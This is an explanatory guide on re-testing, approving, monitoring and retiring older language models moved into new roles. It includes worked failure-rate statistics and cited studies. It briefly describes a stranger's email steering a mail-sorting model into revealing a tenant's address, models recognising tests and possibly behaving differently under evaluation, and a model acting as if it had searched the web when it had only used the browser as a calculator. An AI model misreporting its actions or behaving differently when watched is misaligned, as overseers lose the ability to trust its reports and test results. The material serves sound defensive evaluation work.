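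The risk is higher when the public can send text to the model, even without a chat window. For example, a model that sorts incoming mail reads whatever strangers send. If it can also open tenants' records and write replies, a stranger's email might cause it to reveal where a tenant lives. An approver should therefore check who can get text into the model as well as who is supposed to use it.

An attacker can already use Opus 4.6 through OpenRouter, so an organisation that offers the same model to the public probably adds no danger when it comes to general knowledge, such as how to write malicious software. But an attacker could still use the organisation's model to reach its private records or take actions that only its own system can take. The model could also harm users who aren't attackers, such as a child who uses a school's homework helper and drifts into a conversation that the model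 should have ended.

Children use these systems even when the terms of service forbid it. Anthropic requires users to be at least 18, but in a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 3% of Americans aged 13 to 17 said they had used Claude. Begeek reports that a new Colorado law requires operators of conversational AI to estimate users' ages and to prevent sexually explicit output when they know a user is a minor. An operator that chose a model with a widely reported weakness might struggle to show that it had taken every feasible measure.

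An organisation can sometimes avoid relying on the old safeguard. If the landlord wants his old model to answer the public, he could write 40 standard replies, have the model choose among them, and give it no access to tenants' records. The worst a jailbroken model could then do is send the wrong reply.

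## Designing the re-evaluation: what to test and how many cases

Once an approver knows which old claims have lapsed, what the organisation changed and which safeguards still work, they can decide how much testing the new role needs. Rerunning every old test would waste effort on claims that still hold, and could miss inputs that only the new role receives. Arithmetic on the old results often answers part of what the approver needs to know, so testers can concentrate on what those results don't cover.

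### Three depths of re-evaluation

The scale below is only an illustration, and an organisation could reasonably draw the lines elsewhere.

| Depth | What the testers do | When it is probably enough |
|---|---|---|
| Records review | Read the old results and logs, then try 50 to 100 real inputs from the new role | The role passes the screening list, the model is the same, and the new inputs look like the old ones |
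| Targeted tests | Test each lapsed claim on inputs from the new role | Testers can name the lapsed claims, and the old evidence covers the rest |
| Full evaluation | Write a new safety case and test every claim in it | One error could do serious harm, or so much has changed that nobody can list the lapsed claims |

How much to re-test depends mostly on how much harm one error can do and whether anyone can say exactly which safety claims have lapsed. An old chatbot that tidies meeting notes may need only a records review. If the company also compressed the model to save memory, it should at least test the model's refusals. An approver can start with the records and require more testing if something looks wrong. For example, if 3 of the first 50 answers are nonsense, there is clearly a problem that the records don't show.

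A records review is limited by the quality of the records. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) covers cases where assessors know how many failures occurred but not which kinds. Its solution is to calculate the confidence under each possibility and use the lowest figure. If the landlord's log shows two misfiled messages but not whether either was urgent, he should normally assume that both were when making a claim about urgent messages.

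### Reweighting the old results

Two careful testers can give the same model very different scores if they test it on different mixes of cases. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 pictures of cats and 100 of dogs measures 94% accuracy, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so a customer there would see 90.7%. Either tester could have got that figure by weighting the results for cats and dogs by their real shares.

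An approver can do the same with a new role. Suppose a company's model handles three kinds of message, and the old tests recorded a failure rate for each. In the new role, scanned letters are much more common:

| Kind of message | Failure rate | Old share | Adds to old total | New share | Adds to new total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple requests | 0.1% | 80% | 0.08% | 30% | 0.03% |
| Requests in several parts | 1% | 15% | 0.15% | 30% | 0.30% |
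| Scanned letters | 10% | 5% | 0.50% | 40% | 4.00% |
| All messages | | 100% | 0.73% | 100% | 4.33% |

The model would fail almost six times as often in the new role. The company can work this out without running the model, just by sorting a few hundred of the new role's messages by kind and counting each kind.

The calculation assumes that the model fails as often on each kind of message as it did before, and that no new kind appears. The failure rate on scanned letters, for example, can change if the new role's letters are fainter than the old ones. Wiesbrock recommends dividing inputs into ever finer kinds until the model is about equally likely to fail on any input within a kind. He admits that testers can hardly do this systematically with realistic resources, but argues that a rough division is better than none.

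The old failure rates may also rest on very few cases. If the old test used 1,000 messages in the old proportions, only 50 were scanned letters, and the model failed on 5 of them. A 95% confidence interval for that failure rate runs from about 3% to 22%, so the total for the new role could be between 1.7% and 9%. This uncertainty mattered much less in the old role, where only 1 message in 20 was a scanned letter. If the company marked another 400 scanned letters and the model again failed on one in ten, the range for the total would narrow to roughly 3% to 5.5%. Marking 400 more simple requests would hardly help, because simple requests add only 0.03 percentage points to the total.

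### An upper limit from the shares alone

Old test reports often give only an overall failure rate. An approver who knows the old and new shares can still calculate a limit. Let *p*<sub>i</sub> be the old share of kind *i*, *q*<sub>i</sub> its new share and *f*<sub>i</sub> its failure rate, and let *M* be the largest of the ratios *q*<sub>i</sub> / *p*<sub>i</sub>. Then

*F*<sub>new</sub> = Σ *q*<sub>i</sub> *f*<sub>i</sub> = Σ (*q*<sub>i</sub> / *p*<sub>i</sub>) *p*<sub>i</sub> *f*<sub>i</sub> ≤ *M* Σ *p*<sub>i</sub> *f*<sub>i</sub> = *M* × *F*<sub>old</sub>

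In the example, the ratios are 0.375 for simple requests, 2 for requests in several parts and 8 for scanned letters. *M* is therefore 8, and the new failure rate is at most 8 × 0.73%, or 5.84%. The actual rate is lower, at 4.33%, because the limit also covers the case where every old failure came from scanned letters.

This limit is enough for some decisions. If the company can tolerate failures on 6% of messages, it doesn't need the separate rates, provided the two assumptions hold. If it can tolerate only 5%, it does need them. If it can tolerate only 2%, the calculated rate of 4.33% is too high, and the company could consider sending scanned letters to a person, which may cost less than testing. The model would then handle equal numbers of the other two kinds and fail on 0.55% of them.

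*Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) derives a similar limit for systems that shut down nuclear reactors in an emergency. In its example, a system passes 3,000 simulated emergencies of five kinds without a failure. If real emergencies come in the same proportions, the failure rate is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. But only 6 of the 3,000 tests were of the rarest kind, which the testers expected to make up 0.2% of emergencies. If that kind actually makes up 10.2%, *M* is 51 (10.2 / 0.2) and the limit rises to about 5%. An exact calculation gives 4%, which is 40 times the original limit.

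Adding just 300 tests of the rarest kind cuts the largest possible increase from 40-fold to 2.3-fold. The remaining increase would occur if another kind were more common than expected. With 300 more tests of every kind, the original limit holds as long as no kind's share is underestimated by more than 10 percentage points. Testers who aren't sure what the new role will bring should therefore test rare kinds more than their expected shares would suggest.

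### Kinds of input that nobody has tested

The ratio method fails if the new role includes a kind of input that the old tests lacked, because that input's share of the old tests is zero. The company then needs new cases, and a short calculation shows how many.

Suppose the model's true failure rate on the new kind is *q*. If the cases are independent, the chance that it gets all *N* of them right is (1 − *q*)<sup>*N*</sup>. For 95% confidence, testers want this chance to be no more than 5%:

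(1 − *q*)<sup>*N*</sup> = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *N* × ln(1 − *q*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *q* is small, ln(1 − *q*) is close to −*q*, so

*N* ≈ 3 / *q*

If a model passes n test cases without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. About 3,000 cases without a failure support a rate below 0.1%, and 300 support a rate below 1%. Fifty support only a rate below 6%, so a trial of that size can reveal a gross fault but can't show that a model is reliable. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. Bishop and Povyakalo report that engineers put the protection system of the British nuclear power station Sizewell B through 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claim of at most one failure in 1,000.

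The standard IEC 61508 sets conditions for this kind of calculation. The test cases must have the same mix as real use, and their results must be independent. Testers must have an adequate way to detect failures. There must be more than 100 cases, with no failures. A reactor's protection system can meet these conditions because it resets after every shutdown, and the correct response to a simulated emergency is nearly always to shut down.

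Independent test results are harder to get with a language model. If someone makes 3,000 test messages by rewording 30 originals, the results are far from independent, and the test may provide little more evidence than 30 cases would. Asking the model the same question 100 times shows how much its answers vary but doesn't add 99 new cases. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) describes a more cautious calculation for assessors who have some doubt about independence. A simpler precaution is to draw real messages at random from many senders and dates.

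Failures are also harder to notice in text output. If reviewers catch only 80% of failures, finding none in 300 cases supports a failure rate below 1.25% instead of 1%.

A new kind of message that makes up a small share of the work may need fewer tests. Suppose it accounts for 10% of messages, and the company will let it add at most 0.1 percentage points to the overall failure rate. Its own failure rate must then be below 1%, which takes 300 test cases without a failure to show. If it accounts for only 1% of messages, a failure rate of 10% is enough, which takes 30 cases. This works only if failures on every kind of message do about the same harm. The landlord can't accept missing one in ten gas leaks, even if they make up a tiny share of his messages.

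*Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) uses a related estimate to decide on extra tests when the mix of inputs changes. After *t* clean tests on one kind of input, it estimates that kind's failure rate as 1 / (*t* + 2), then multiplies this rate by the kind's share of all inputs. With 98 clean tests and a share of 5%, that kind of input adds 0.05 percentage points to the estimated total risk. If its share rises to 40%, it adds 0.4 points, and testers would need 798 clean tests in all to bring that back to 0.05. The number of tests needed grows roughly in proportion to the share. An organisation can keep testing until the estimated risk is back at its old level, or run a fixed number of tests and accept whatever reduction in estimated risk they bring.

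Rare but serious inputs take a long time to collect. If 1 in 100 of the landlord's enquiries is urgent, he would have to read about 30,000 to find 300 urgent ones, which would take 125 hours at 15 seconds each. It would be quicker to add urgent messages from the telephone log or ask staff to write some, but people who phone in may describe a gas leak differently from people who use the website, and staff may write clearer messages than frightened tenants. A test of 100 real urgent messages, which can support a claim that the error rate is below 3%, may be more useful than a test of 300 artificial ones.

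### Small variations on each case

A model that gets a message right may get a slightly different version wrong. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proposes a method that combines the operational profile with tests of such variations. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) extends this method to images and robots.

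The method divides all possible inputs into cells small enough that every input in a cell should have the same right answer. The testers estimate from data how often real inputs fall into each cell. They then test the model on random inputs from each cell and count the wrong answers. They multiply each cell's failure rate by its share of real use and add the results. This is the same calculation as in the scanned letters example, with thousands of cells instead of three kinds. The method also gives a margin of error.

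Dong and colleagues first tried their method on invented data. Each input was a point on a square, and the model sorted the points into two categories. They divided the square into 62,500 cells. The average failure rate across cells was 0.30%, but it rose to 0.49% when they weighted each cell by how often its inputs would occur in use, because the model made most of its mistakes near the border between the categories, where inputs were also most common.

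In principle this suits redeployment, because an organisation could keep the failure rate for each cell and replace only the shares. Dong and colleagues demonstrated the method on image classifiers, a simulated underwater robot and a real wheeled robot, but not on language models. The method relies on similar inputs having the same right answer. That is often true of images, but in text, "I can smell gas" and "I can't smell gas" differ by only two characters and need opposite labels.

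The landlord could still apply the idea by taking 100 real enquiries, having someone reword each in five ways that don't change the right answer, and counting how often the model changes its label. If the label often changes, the model's score on the original messages depends partly on how they happened to be worded.

### Testing with the new role's users and circumstances

Error rates are easiest to calculate when an answer is either right or wrong, but whether advice is safe can depend on who receives it. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tested this by asking GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro questions about health and money. Professionals in healthcare and financial advice wrote profiles of people with low, medium and high vulnerability, based on factors such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. An AI grader then scored each answer for safety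 from 1 to 7, once without a profile and once with one.

Grading the answers without a user profile in effect meant grading them for an average user, and they scored about 5, which the researchers label "safe". When the grader had the profile of a highly vulnerable user, the same answers scored about 3, or "somewhat unsafe". For users with low vulnerability, they scored 5 to 6. For users with medium vulnerability, the score fell by about a point for health advice but hardly changed for financial advice.

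Because users might explain their situation, Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five personal facts to the questions. The score for highly vulnerable users rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the score the grader gave when it had no profile. Scores did not differ significantly between the facts that professionals considered most relevant and those that users said they would probably mention, since the two lists were nearly the same.

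The researchers didn't check their grader against human experts, and they used only three profiles for each level of vulnerability in each topic. The direction of the effect is therefore more reliable than its size. The effect still matters a lot for a company that moves a model from helping its own accountants to answering callers on a debt helpline. Advice to pay off a credit card quickly is often good, but it could be dangerous for someone who would then miss the rent. Testers should write a few profiles of likely callers, including people in serious trouble, and judge every answer against them.

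AI graders may be poor at judging safety in context. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models as judges of safety. They could learn from new information, but were generally unlikely to change their verdicts when the context or the definition of safety conflicted with what they already tended to consider safe. The grader in *Safe for Whom?* lowered its scores when it had a profile, so graders don't ignore context completely. But a landlord whose model may give a tenant's address to staff and not to the public can't assume that a grader will apply that rule. Someone who knows the role should mark a sample by hand, especially cases where the role's rules are unusual, and compare the marks with the grader's.

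Paired cases also test whether a model notices circumstances. *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (2026) describes tests that present a scenario twice, the second time with an added fact that changes the best action. The researchers score the two versions separately, and a large gap means the model keeps giving the usual answer when that answer no longer applies. The landlord could pair "the lift is out of order", which he treats as routine, with the same message plus "and my husband is stuck in it". If the model gets 95% of the plain messages right but only 60% of the altered ones, an ordinary accuracy test would have hidden the problem.

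### Reusing the procedure instead of the score

Chen (2026), in *Institutional Red-Teaming*, argues that the test procedure carries over to a new deployment, but the numbers it produced elsewhere do not. The evidence comes from a simple game in which three AI agents each hold some resources and must together contribute enough to a common fund. If they fall short, a rule determines which of them is eliminated. Chen ran 33,924 games with seven models and five rules, keeping the task the same and changing only the rule.

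Changing the rule moved the average share of agents eliminated by 22 to 58 percentage points, depending on the model. Eliminating the richest agent was the safest of the five rules for Gemini 3 Pro but the least safe for four other models. Small changes in wording also mattered, even when the payoffs stayed the same. In single-round games, GPT-5.1 agents let the poorest agent be eliminated 81% of the time when the instructions named the poorest as the one who would lose, and 22% of the time when they did not.

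A game with three agents differs greatly from office work, so these numbers don't show how much a mail sorter's behaviour would change in a new role. They do support testing a model with the exact instructions and rules it will work under. The landlord can also use the same method to find the cause of a change. If he tests the model on 300 enquiries with the old instructions and then with the new ones, keeping everything else the same, he can attribute any consistent difference in the results to the instructions.

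### Tests the model has seen, and tests it can recognise

A model's training text can include published tests and their answers, so a high score on such a test may partly reflect memorisation. Older models have an advantage here because they can't have memorised anything written after their training ended. The landlord can test the model on last month's enquiries with little risk of this problem, as long as nobody has used them to fine-tune the model or saved them in its notes. If the model can search the web, he should also make sure that it can't look up the answers.

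Old tests may no longer suit the role even if the model has never seen them. Evaluators should check the old answers against current rules and remove questions unrelated to the new job, since easy ones can raise the average score.

A harder problem is that a model may behave differently when its input looks like a test. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work as tests or real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of records from ordinary tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. Tests were often recognisable by their format, such as exam-style questions. The model could therefore distinguish tests from real use when asked, but this doesn't show that it always acted on the difference. However, in tests designed to reveal misbehaviour, its reasoning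 mentioned the possibility of a test in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% in real use.

To solve this, the researchers took a random sample of real ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, cut each off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next answer. Before releasing the model, they could then count how often it misbehaved. The model recognised these test conversations as tests about as rarely as it mistook real conversations for tests.

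The predictions were useful but uneven. When the rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by at least half between models, the method predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. These figures cover only the categories where the researchers could compare the two. But for GPT-5.4, the method did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Its worst error was in predicting how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the actual figure was 35.2.

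Williams and colleagues were putting a new model into an existing role, but the method also works for an old model moving to a new role. A person or system usually does the job already, so the organisation can run the old model on incoming inputs and compare its answers with the current ones, without acting on the model's answers. For the landlord, this would mean having the model label a few thousand enquiries while staff still sort them by hand. He would need to protect the tenants' privacy, and he should use recent messages. In the OpenAI study, predictions from recent conversations were off by a factor of 1.75 on average, compared with 2.44 for predictions from a public collection from 2023 and 2024.

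Agents with tools are harder to test like this because a realistic test could do real damage. The false murder tip, for example, came from a test on live websites. The OpenAI researchers instead had a second model imitate the tools' responses. They gave it a copy of the code the agent was working on and examples of past responses. When a third model was shown a real and a simulated record and asked to pick the real one, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. When the second model had neither the code nor the examples, the third model chose the simulated record 11.6% of the time.

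Williams and colleagues point out that a sample of a million ordinary conversations will probably not include a disaster that happens once in 10 million. Testers therefore still need artificial cases for the worst outcomes, along with attack tests, even though a model may recognise them as tests.

### Setting the pass mark first

If testers choose the pass mark after seeing the results, they can nearly always find one that the model meets. Wiesbrock recommends setting the required accuracy and confidence level before testing, since these determine how many cases the test needs and when it is finished. Chen also requires stated limits for each kind of failure before approving a rule.

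Repeating a test until the model passes has a similar effect. A model that fails on 1% of inputs has a 5% chance of passing all 300 cases in a test. If a team runs five such tests, each on new cases, and reports only the best, the chance that it reports a perfect result rises to 23%. The team should decide in advance how many attempts it will make and record all of them. If it changes the model or its instructions after a failure, it should start again with new cases, as the engineers of reactor protection systems do.

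A rule of no failures at all is simple but hard on good models. Allowing a few failures in a larger test gives the same protection against a bad model and rejects fewer good ones:

| Cases | Failures allowed | Chance of passing if the true failure rate is 1% | Chance of passing if it is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 5% | 74% |
| 475 | 1 | 5% | 92% |
| 630 | 2 | 5% | 97% |

With 300 cases, about a quarter of models whose failure rate is one tenth of the allowed maximum would fail the test by chance. Whether the extra 330 cases are worth marking depends on how serious it would be to reject a good model.

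The pass mark also has to reflect the human checks in the new role. The landlord originally accepted a system that missed 0.2% of urgent requests, with a clerk rereading the routine pile. If he wants the same result for enquiries without a clerk, the model alone must miss fewer than 0.2% of urgent messages. Showing that would take about 1,500 urgent messages with no misses, and a model that missed 2% of urgent repair requests would almost certainly fail. If a clerk again catches nine in ten misses, the model only has to miss fewer than 2%, and 150 urgent messages with no misses would support that.

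Even then, a model whose true error rate is close to 2% will probably make a mistake or two in 150 cases. The landlord would then have to improve the model, add a second check or accept that he may miss more urgent messages than before. He should write down which he would do before anyone runs the test.

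## Approving, monitoring and withdrawing the redeployed model

Good test results show that an old model can do the new job. But a newer model might do it better or for less money, and a simple rule might do it without any model. An approver should compare the old model with these alternatives before approving it.

### Old model, new model or no model

People often forget that they can do without a model. The landlord could use his enquiry form to ask tenants whether there is a gas leak, a flood or anyone in danger, and send every "yes" straight to a person. Some tenants would tick the wrong box, but anyone can see how the form works, and no provider can retire it.

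Newer models usually have the advantage on price. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004. The fall slows from 75-fold a year when models first reach a score to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Models could already sort mail years ago, so the slower rate is probably the better guide for minor office roles.

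A company gets these savings only if it switches models. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) found that the posted prices of models already on sale mostly stay the same. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists the older Claude Haiku 4.5 at $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, and the newer Haiku 5.5 at $0.10 and $0.50 for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. Savings can be smaller than the difference in per-token prices, because newer Claude models split the same text into about 30% more tokens. Sonnet 5.5 costs a third less per token than Sonnet 4.5, but only about 13% less for the same text.

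Suppose the insurer's million emails a month each need 600 input tokens, including instructions, and 5 output tokens. Haiku 4.5 would cost $625 a month and Haiku 5.5 about $81, after allowing for the extra tokens. For the landlord's 3,000 enquiries a month, the saving would be less than $2, so price shouldn't affect his decision.

The insurer's saving would disappear if the newer model wrote about 1,100 tokens of reasoning per email before answering. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling because reasoning models' token use rose faster than the price per token fell. In the tests in *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), reasoning made up a median of 94.7% of the cost, which is wasteful for work such as routing messages. A company that switches to a newer model should therefore check whether it can turn reasoning down or off.

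### Known faults and unknown ones

The best reason to keep the familiar model is that staff know its faults and have built instructions and checks around them. A newer model with a better average score can still fail on cases that the old one handled well.

Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, measured how often a newer model does worse than its predecessor on individual questions. They asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each of 900 questions 50 times. They counted a change on a question only if the share of correct answers moved by at least 20 percentage points and chance was an unlikely explanation. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, average scores rose on all three sets of questions, but the newer model did reliably worse on 5.0% of the knowledge questions, 6.0% of the mathematics problems and 8.3% of the instruction-following tasks. Xu and Wu chose question sets that these models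 found fairly hard, so the shares would probably be lower for easy work.

The instruction-following score fell by 3.9 points from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol under strict marking, but by only 0.04 points when the marking ignored small differences in format. A person reading the answers might not notice the change, but the landlord's software might reject some of them if it accepts only the exact words "urgent" and "routine".

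However, replacing a model can go well. Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, describe how the software company Verint replaced Claude 3 Haiku in a question-answering service that handles 5.3 million chats a month. They compared 11 candidates with the old model, using its performance as the minimum standard. They dropped two that couldn't reliably produce the required format, three that weren't clearly more accurate and one that was too slow. As the main replacement they chose Qwen3-32B, which was cheaper and had an estimated accuracy 6 to 10 percentage points higher.

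The testing took some care but not a huge number of cases. Three assessors marked 146 answers by hand to check how reliable automatic graders were. On the company's own questions, even the best grader passed 37.5% of the wrong answers, and the team corrected for this in its estimates. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that the software company Tursio needed a couple of months to adapt its instructions the first time it changed models, but only a couple of weeks once it had a set of tests and a procedure.

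The old model has less of an advantage in a new role, where the organisation has to collect and mark new cases anyway. The organisation can run a newer model on the same cases for a few dollars, plus some time adapting the instructions. If the two do about equally well, the old model is a reasonable choice for a low-volume job, especially one with a strict format. If the newer model is clearly better, familiarity is a weak reason to keep the old one, since the provider will probably force a change before long. At Verint, such changes happen about every 12 months.

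### What an approval should record

An approval should cover one model in one role, with enough detail for someone else to tell when it no longer applies. For the landlord, it could fit on a page:

| Entry | What the landlord writes |
|---|---|
| Version | Hash of the parameter file, stored precision, and a copy of the instructions |
| Role | Label website enquiries "urgent" or "routine", up to 4,000 a month |
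| Excluded uses | Replying to tenants, booking repairs, assessing tenants |
| Assumptions | A clerk rereads the routine pile every afternoon; messages are in English; the form tells tenants to phone in an emergency |
| Owner | The lettings manager, who can switch the model off, and a named deputy |
| Expiry date | June 1, 2027 |
| Events that reopen the approval | A change to anything above, a missed emergency, a relevant new law, a published jailbreak that works on this model, or an alarm from monitoring |

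Listing the excluded uses matters because people who later consider them probably won't have read the test report. The owner should be one person rather than a team, because the last team member interested in the model can leave without anyone noticing.

With an expiry date, the model stops running unless someone renews its approval. If nobody renews it by June 1, enquiries go back to staff. Without a date, the model would probably keep running by default, because busy people tend to leave a working system alone. The six-month period is a matter of judgement. It could be two years where the right answers hardly change, and much shorter where they change often. If a provider hosts the model, the approval should also expire early enough to leave time for a replacement before the provider's retirement date.

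### How a role creeps back towards higher stakes

A role can become riskier without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose the landlord's model starts work in January under the approval above. In March, a manager tells staff to answer urgent messages first, so the clerk often doesn't reach the routine pile until the next day. In May, the clerk leaves and nobody takes over the rereading. In July, a programmer connects the labels to the repair contractor's calendar, so labelling a message "routine" books a visit three weeks away. In September, another team starts counting each tenant's urgent messages to help decide whose lease to renew.

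Each change probably seemed sensible because the person making it compared it with how things worked the month before. But since January, the model has lost its human check and begun to affect who keeps their home. Growth in volume is hard to notice for the same reason. If the number of messages rises by 10% a month, no month looks unusual, but after two years the model handles almost ten times as many.

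New users can also raise the stakes. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a 2026 report from the US standards agency NIST, Rao, Keller and colleagues quote a workshop participant who said it "changes the stakes" whether the users are, for example, children or doctors.

The owner can catch gradual expansion of the model's role by comparing its current role with the approved one instead of with last month's. Software can also enforce some limits, such as a cap of 4,000 messages a month or an account that can only write labels. New uses of a hosted model are easier to spot if each use has its own access key, and Anthropic lets customers export their usage by key and model. The owner can also ask the people who receive the labels what they would do if the model stopped tomorrow, which may reveal uses that nobody approved.

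### Monitoring when right answers come late or never

The most direct way to monitor a model is to compare its answers with the right ones. In medicine, according to *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025), the right answers after deployment are "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". Office work has the same problem, since the insurer may learn that it misfiled an email only when the customer complains, if at all. As partial substitutes for this comparison, the insurer can combine input statistics, human review of a sample, and incident reports.

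Input statistics show whether the model is still receiving the kind of messages it was tested on. Let *p*<sub>i</sub> be the share of kind *i* at approval and *q*<sub>i</sub> its share this week. A simple measure of the change is

*D* = ½ Σ |*p*<sub>i</sub> − *q*<sub>i</sub>|

Suppose that at approval, 70% of emails were plain text, 20% had attachments and 10% used a partner company's template. This week the shares are 55%, 20% and 25%. The shares have changed by 15, 0 and 15 percentage points, and *D* is half the total, or 15%. This is the share of emails that would have to change type to restore the old mix. The insurer might investigate when *D* exceeds 10%. It should base the limit on how large a change would matter in practice rather than on statistical significance, because with about 230,000 emails a week, even a rise in attachments from 20% to 20.3% would be statistically significant.

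These statistics can be calculated without knowing the right answers. However, they react to harmless shifts and miss concept shift, because *D* stays near zero if only the right answers change. The insurer can also monitor the model's outputs, since a sudden fall in the share of emails sent to one folder may indicate a fault.

### A weekly sample of 200

To learn the failure rate itself, somebody has to check some of the outputs. Suppose the insurer's staff review 200 randomly chosen emails a week and raise an alarm if the model misfiled 6 or more. At the expected failure rate of 1%, the average number of failures in the sample is λ = 200 × 0.01 = 2. The Poisson approximation, which suits counts of rare and independent events, gives the chance of an alarm as

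P(6 or more) = 1 − e<sup>−λ</sup> (1 + λ + λ²/2! + λ³/3! + λ⁴/4! + λ⁵/5!)

With λ = 2, this is about 1.7%, or one false alarm every 60 weeks on average. If the failure rate rises to 4%, λ is 8 and the chance of an alarm is about 81% a week. The chance of missing such a rise two weeks running is less than 4%. A different alarm level changes the balance:

| Failures that raise an alarm | False alarms at a 1% failure rate | Weeks with an alarm at 2% | Weeks with an alarm at 4% |
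|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 5.3% | 37% | 90% |
| 6 or more | 1.7% | 21% | 81% |
| 7 or more | 0.5% | 11% | 69% |

The weekly rule is poor at detecting a smaller rise. If the failure rate doubles to 2%, the insurer would wait almost five weeks on average for an alarm at 6 failures. Adding up the failures over four weeks works better. With an alarm at 15 failures in 800 emails, the insurer would detect a 2% rate in about 63% of four-week periods. Four separate weekly checks would detect it about as often, but would cause almost four times as many false alarms. The insurer could use both rules, so that it doesn't have to wait four weeks to detect a sudden fault.

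Neither rule helps much with rare, serious errors. If 1 in 100 misfiled emails comes from someone whose home has flooded, these errors make up about 1 email in 10,000, and a weekly sample of 200 would include one roughly once a year. The insurer could take a separate sample of emails that mention water damage. When a customer later makes a flood claim, staff could also check where the model filed that customer's first email.

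Incident reports can reveal serious errors that a sample misses, but their number is a poor measure of the failure rate. A participant quoted by Rao and colleagues warned that people tend to ignore automatic surveys unless they are unhappy. Some of those affected may also not know that they can complain, so an approver shouldn't assume that a month without complaints was free of errors. The report form should have fields for what happened and when, so that someone can find the message in the logs.

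### How well current methods work

*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents D3M, a method for detecting when a model is failing without knowing the right answers. It checks whether plausible versions of the model disagree with one another more on new inputs than they did before. Under certain assumptions, it reliably detects harmful shifts in the inputs and rarely raises an alarm over harmless ones. It worked on images and health records, but its detection rate varied between runs, so it needs careful tuning.

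Customers of a hosted language model usually can't apply D3M, because it needs access to how the model was built. The insurer could instead try a simpler check based on the same idea, in which a newer model also sorts a few thousand emails a week and staff read those on which the two models disagree. A rise in disagreement would be a reason to look more closely, but the check won't find a mistake that both models make.

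The wider field of AI monitoring is still immature. In three workshops in 2025 and a review of 87 papers, Rao and colleagues found no trusted standards for monitoring methods and no settled view on how often to monitor. Workshop participants were also unsure what to do once monitoring had found an anomaly. An organisation should decide in advance how it will respond. The insurer, for example, might review another 400 emails the same day after one alarm and send all email back to staff after a second.

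When a model has got worse, it can be retrained on recent data, but Guan and colleagues warn that it can lose older knowledge in the process, such as how to recognise a rare disease. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, a chapter of a training text on an EU website, says that small updates are quicker, while full retraining takes more resources but can avoid biases that build up over many updates. Either way, the changed model needs new tests, so retraining too often would waste effort. Retraining isn't always urgent. In one study that Guan and colleagues review, based on 1.83 million hospital records from Maryland, models that predicted deaths in hospital could stay effective for more than a year.

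The practical ways to correct a hosted language model are usually to give it new instructions, supply current documents with each question, or switch to a different model. Fine-tuning is becoming harder to get. OpenAI has already closed its fine-tuning service to new customers and will stop existing customers from starting new jobs on January 6, 2027.

### Withdrawing the model

An organisation may withdraw a model because its approval has expired, monitoring has found a fault or a better option exists, but often the provider decides when the model is withdrawn. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. On September 30, 2026, it told customers that it would retire Sonnet 4.5 on November 30. It had promised to keep Haiku 4.5 until at least October 15, 2026, so the insurer could now receive two months' notice at any time.

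OpenAI's policy is to give at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, three months for specialised versions and as little as two weeks for previews, or less if safety requires it. But on October 14, 2026, it gave only three months' notice that it would retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027. The announced date, rather than the policy, determines how long customers have, and their software can check that date automatically.

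A model's retirement date can also depend on who hosts it. Anthropic retired Opus 4.1 on its own service in August 2026, but its price list still shows the model as available through Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed service. Opus 4 remains available only on Google's service. An organisation can therefore keep using a model for longer by moving to another platform, but it needs to check the filters and settings there before relying on old test results.

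Many organisations replace retired models too late. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, studied changes to public code on GitHub that replaced retired models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An estimated 82% of the changes came after the shutdown date, and the median delay across all matched changes was 39 days. The late share was 89% for Anthropic's models, which had 60 to 114 days' notice, and 13% for an OpenAI service that gave a year's notice. Not all of these late changes followed a breakdown. Reviewers classed 40% of them as repairs to a working application, and some of the rest came from projects that nobody was using. Public code includes many hobby projects, so companies may do better.

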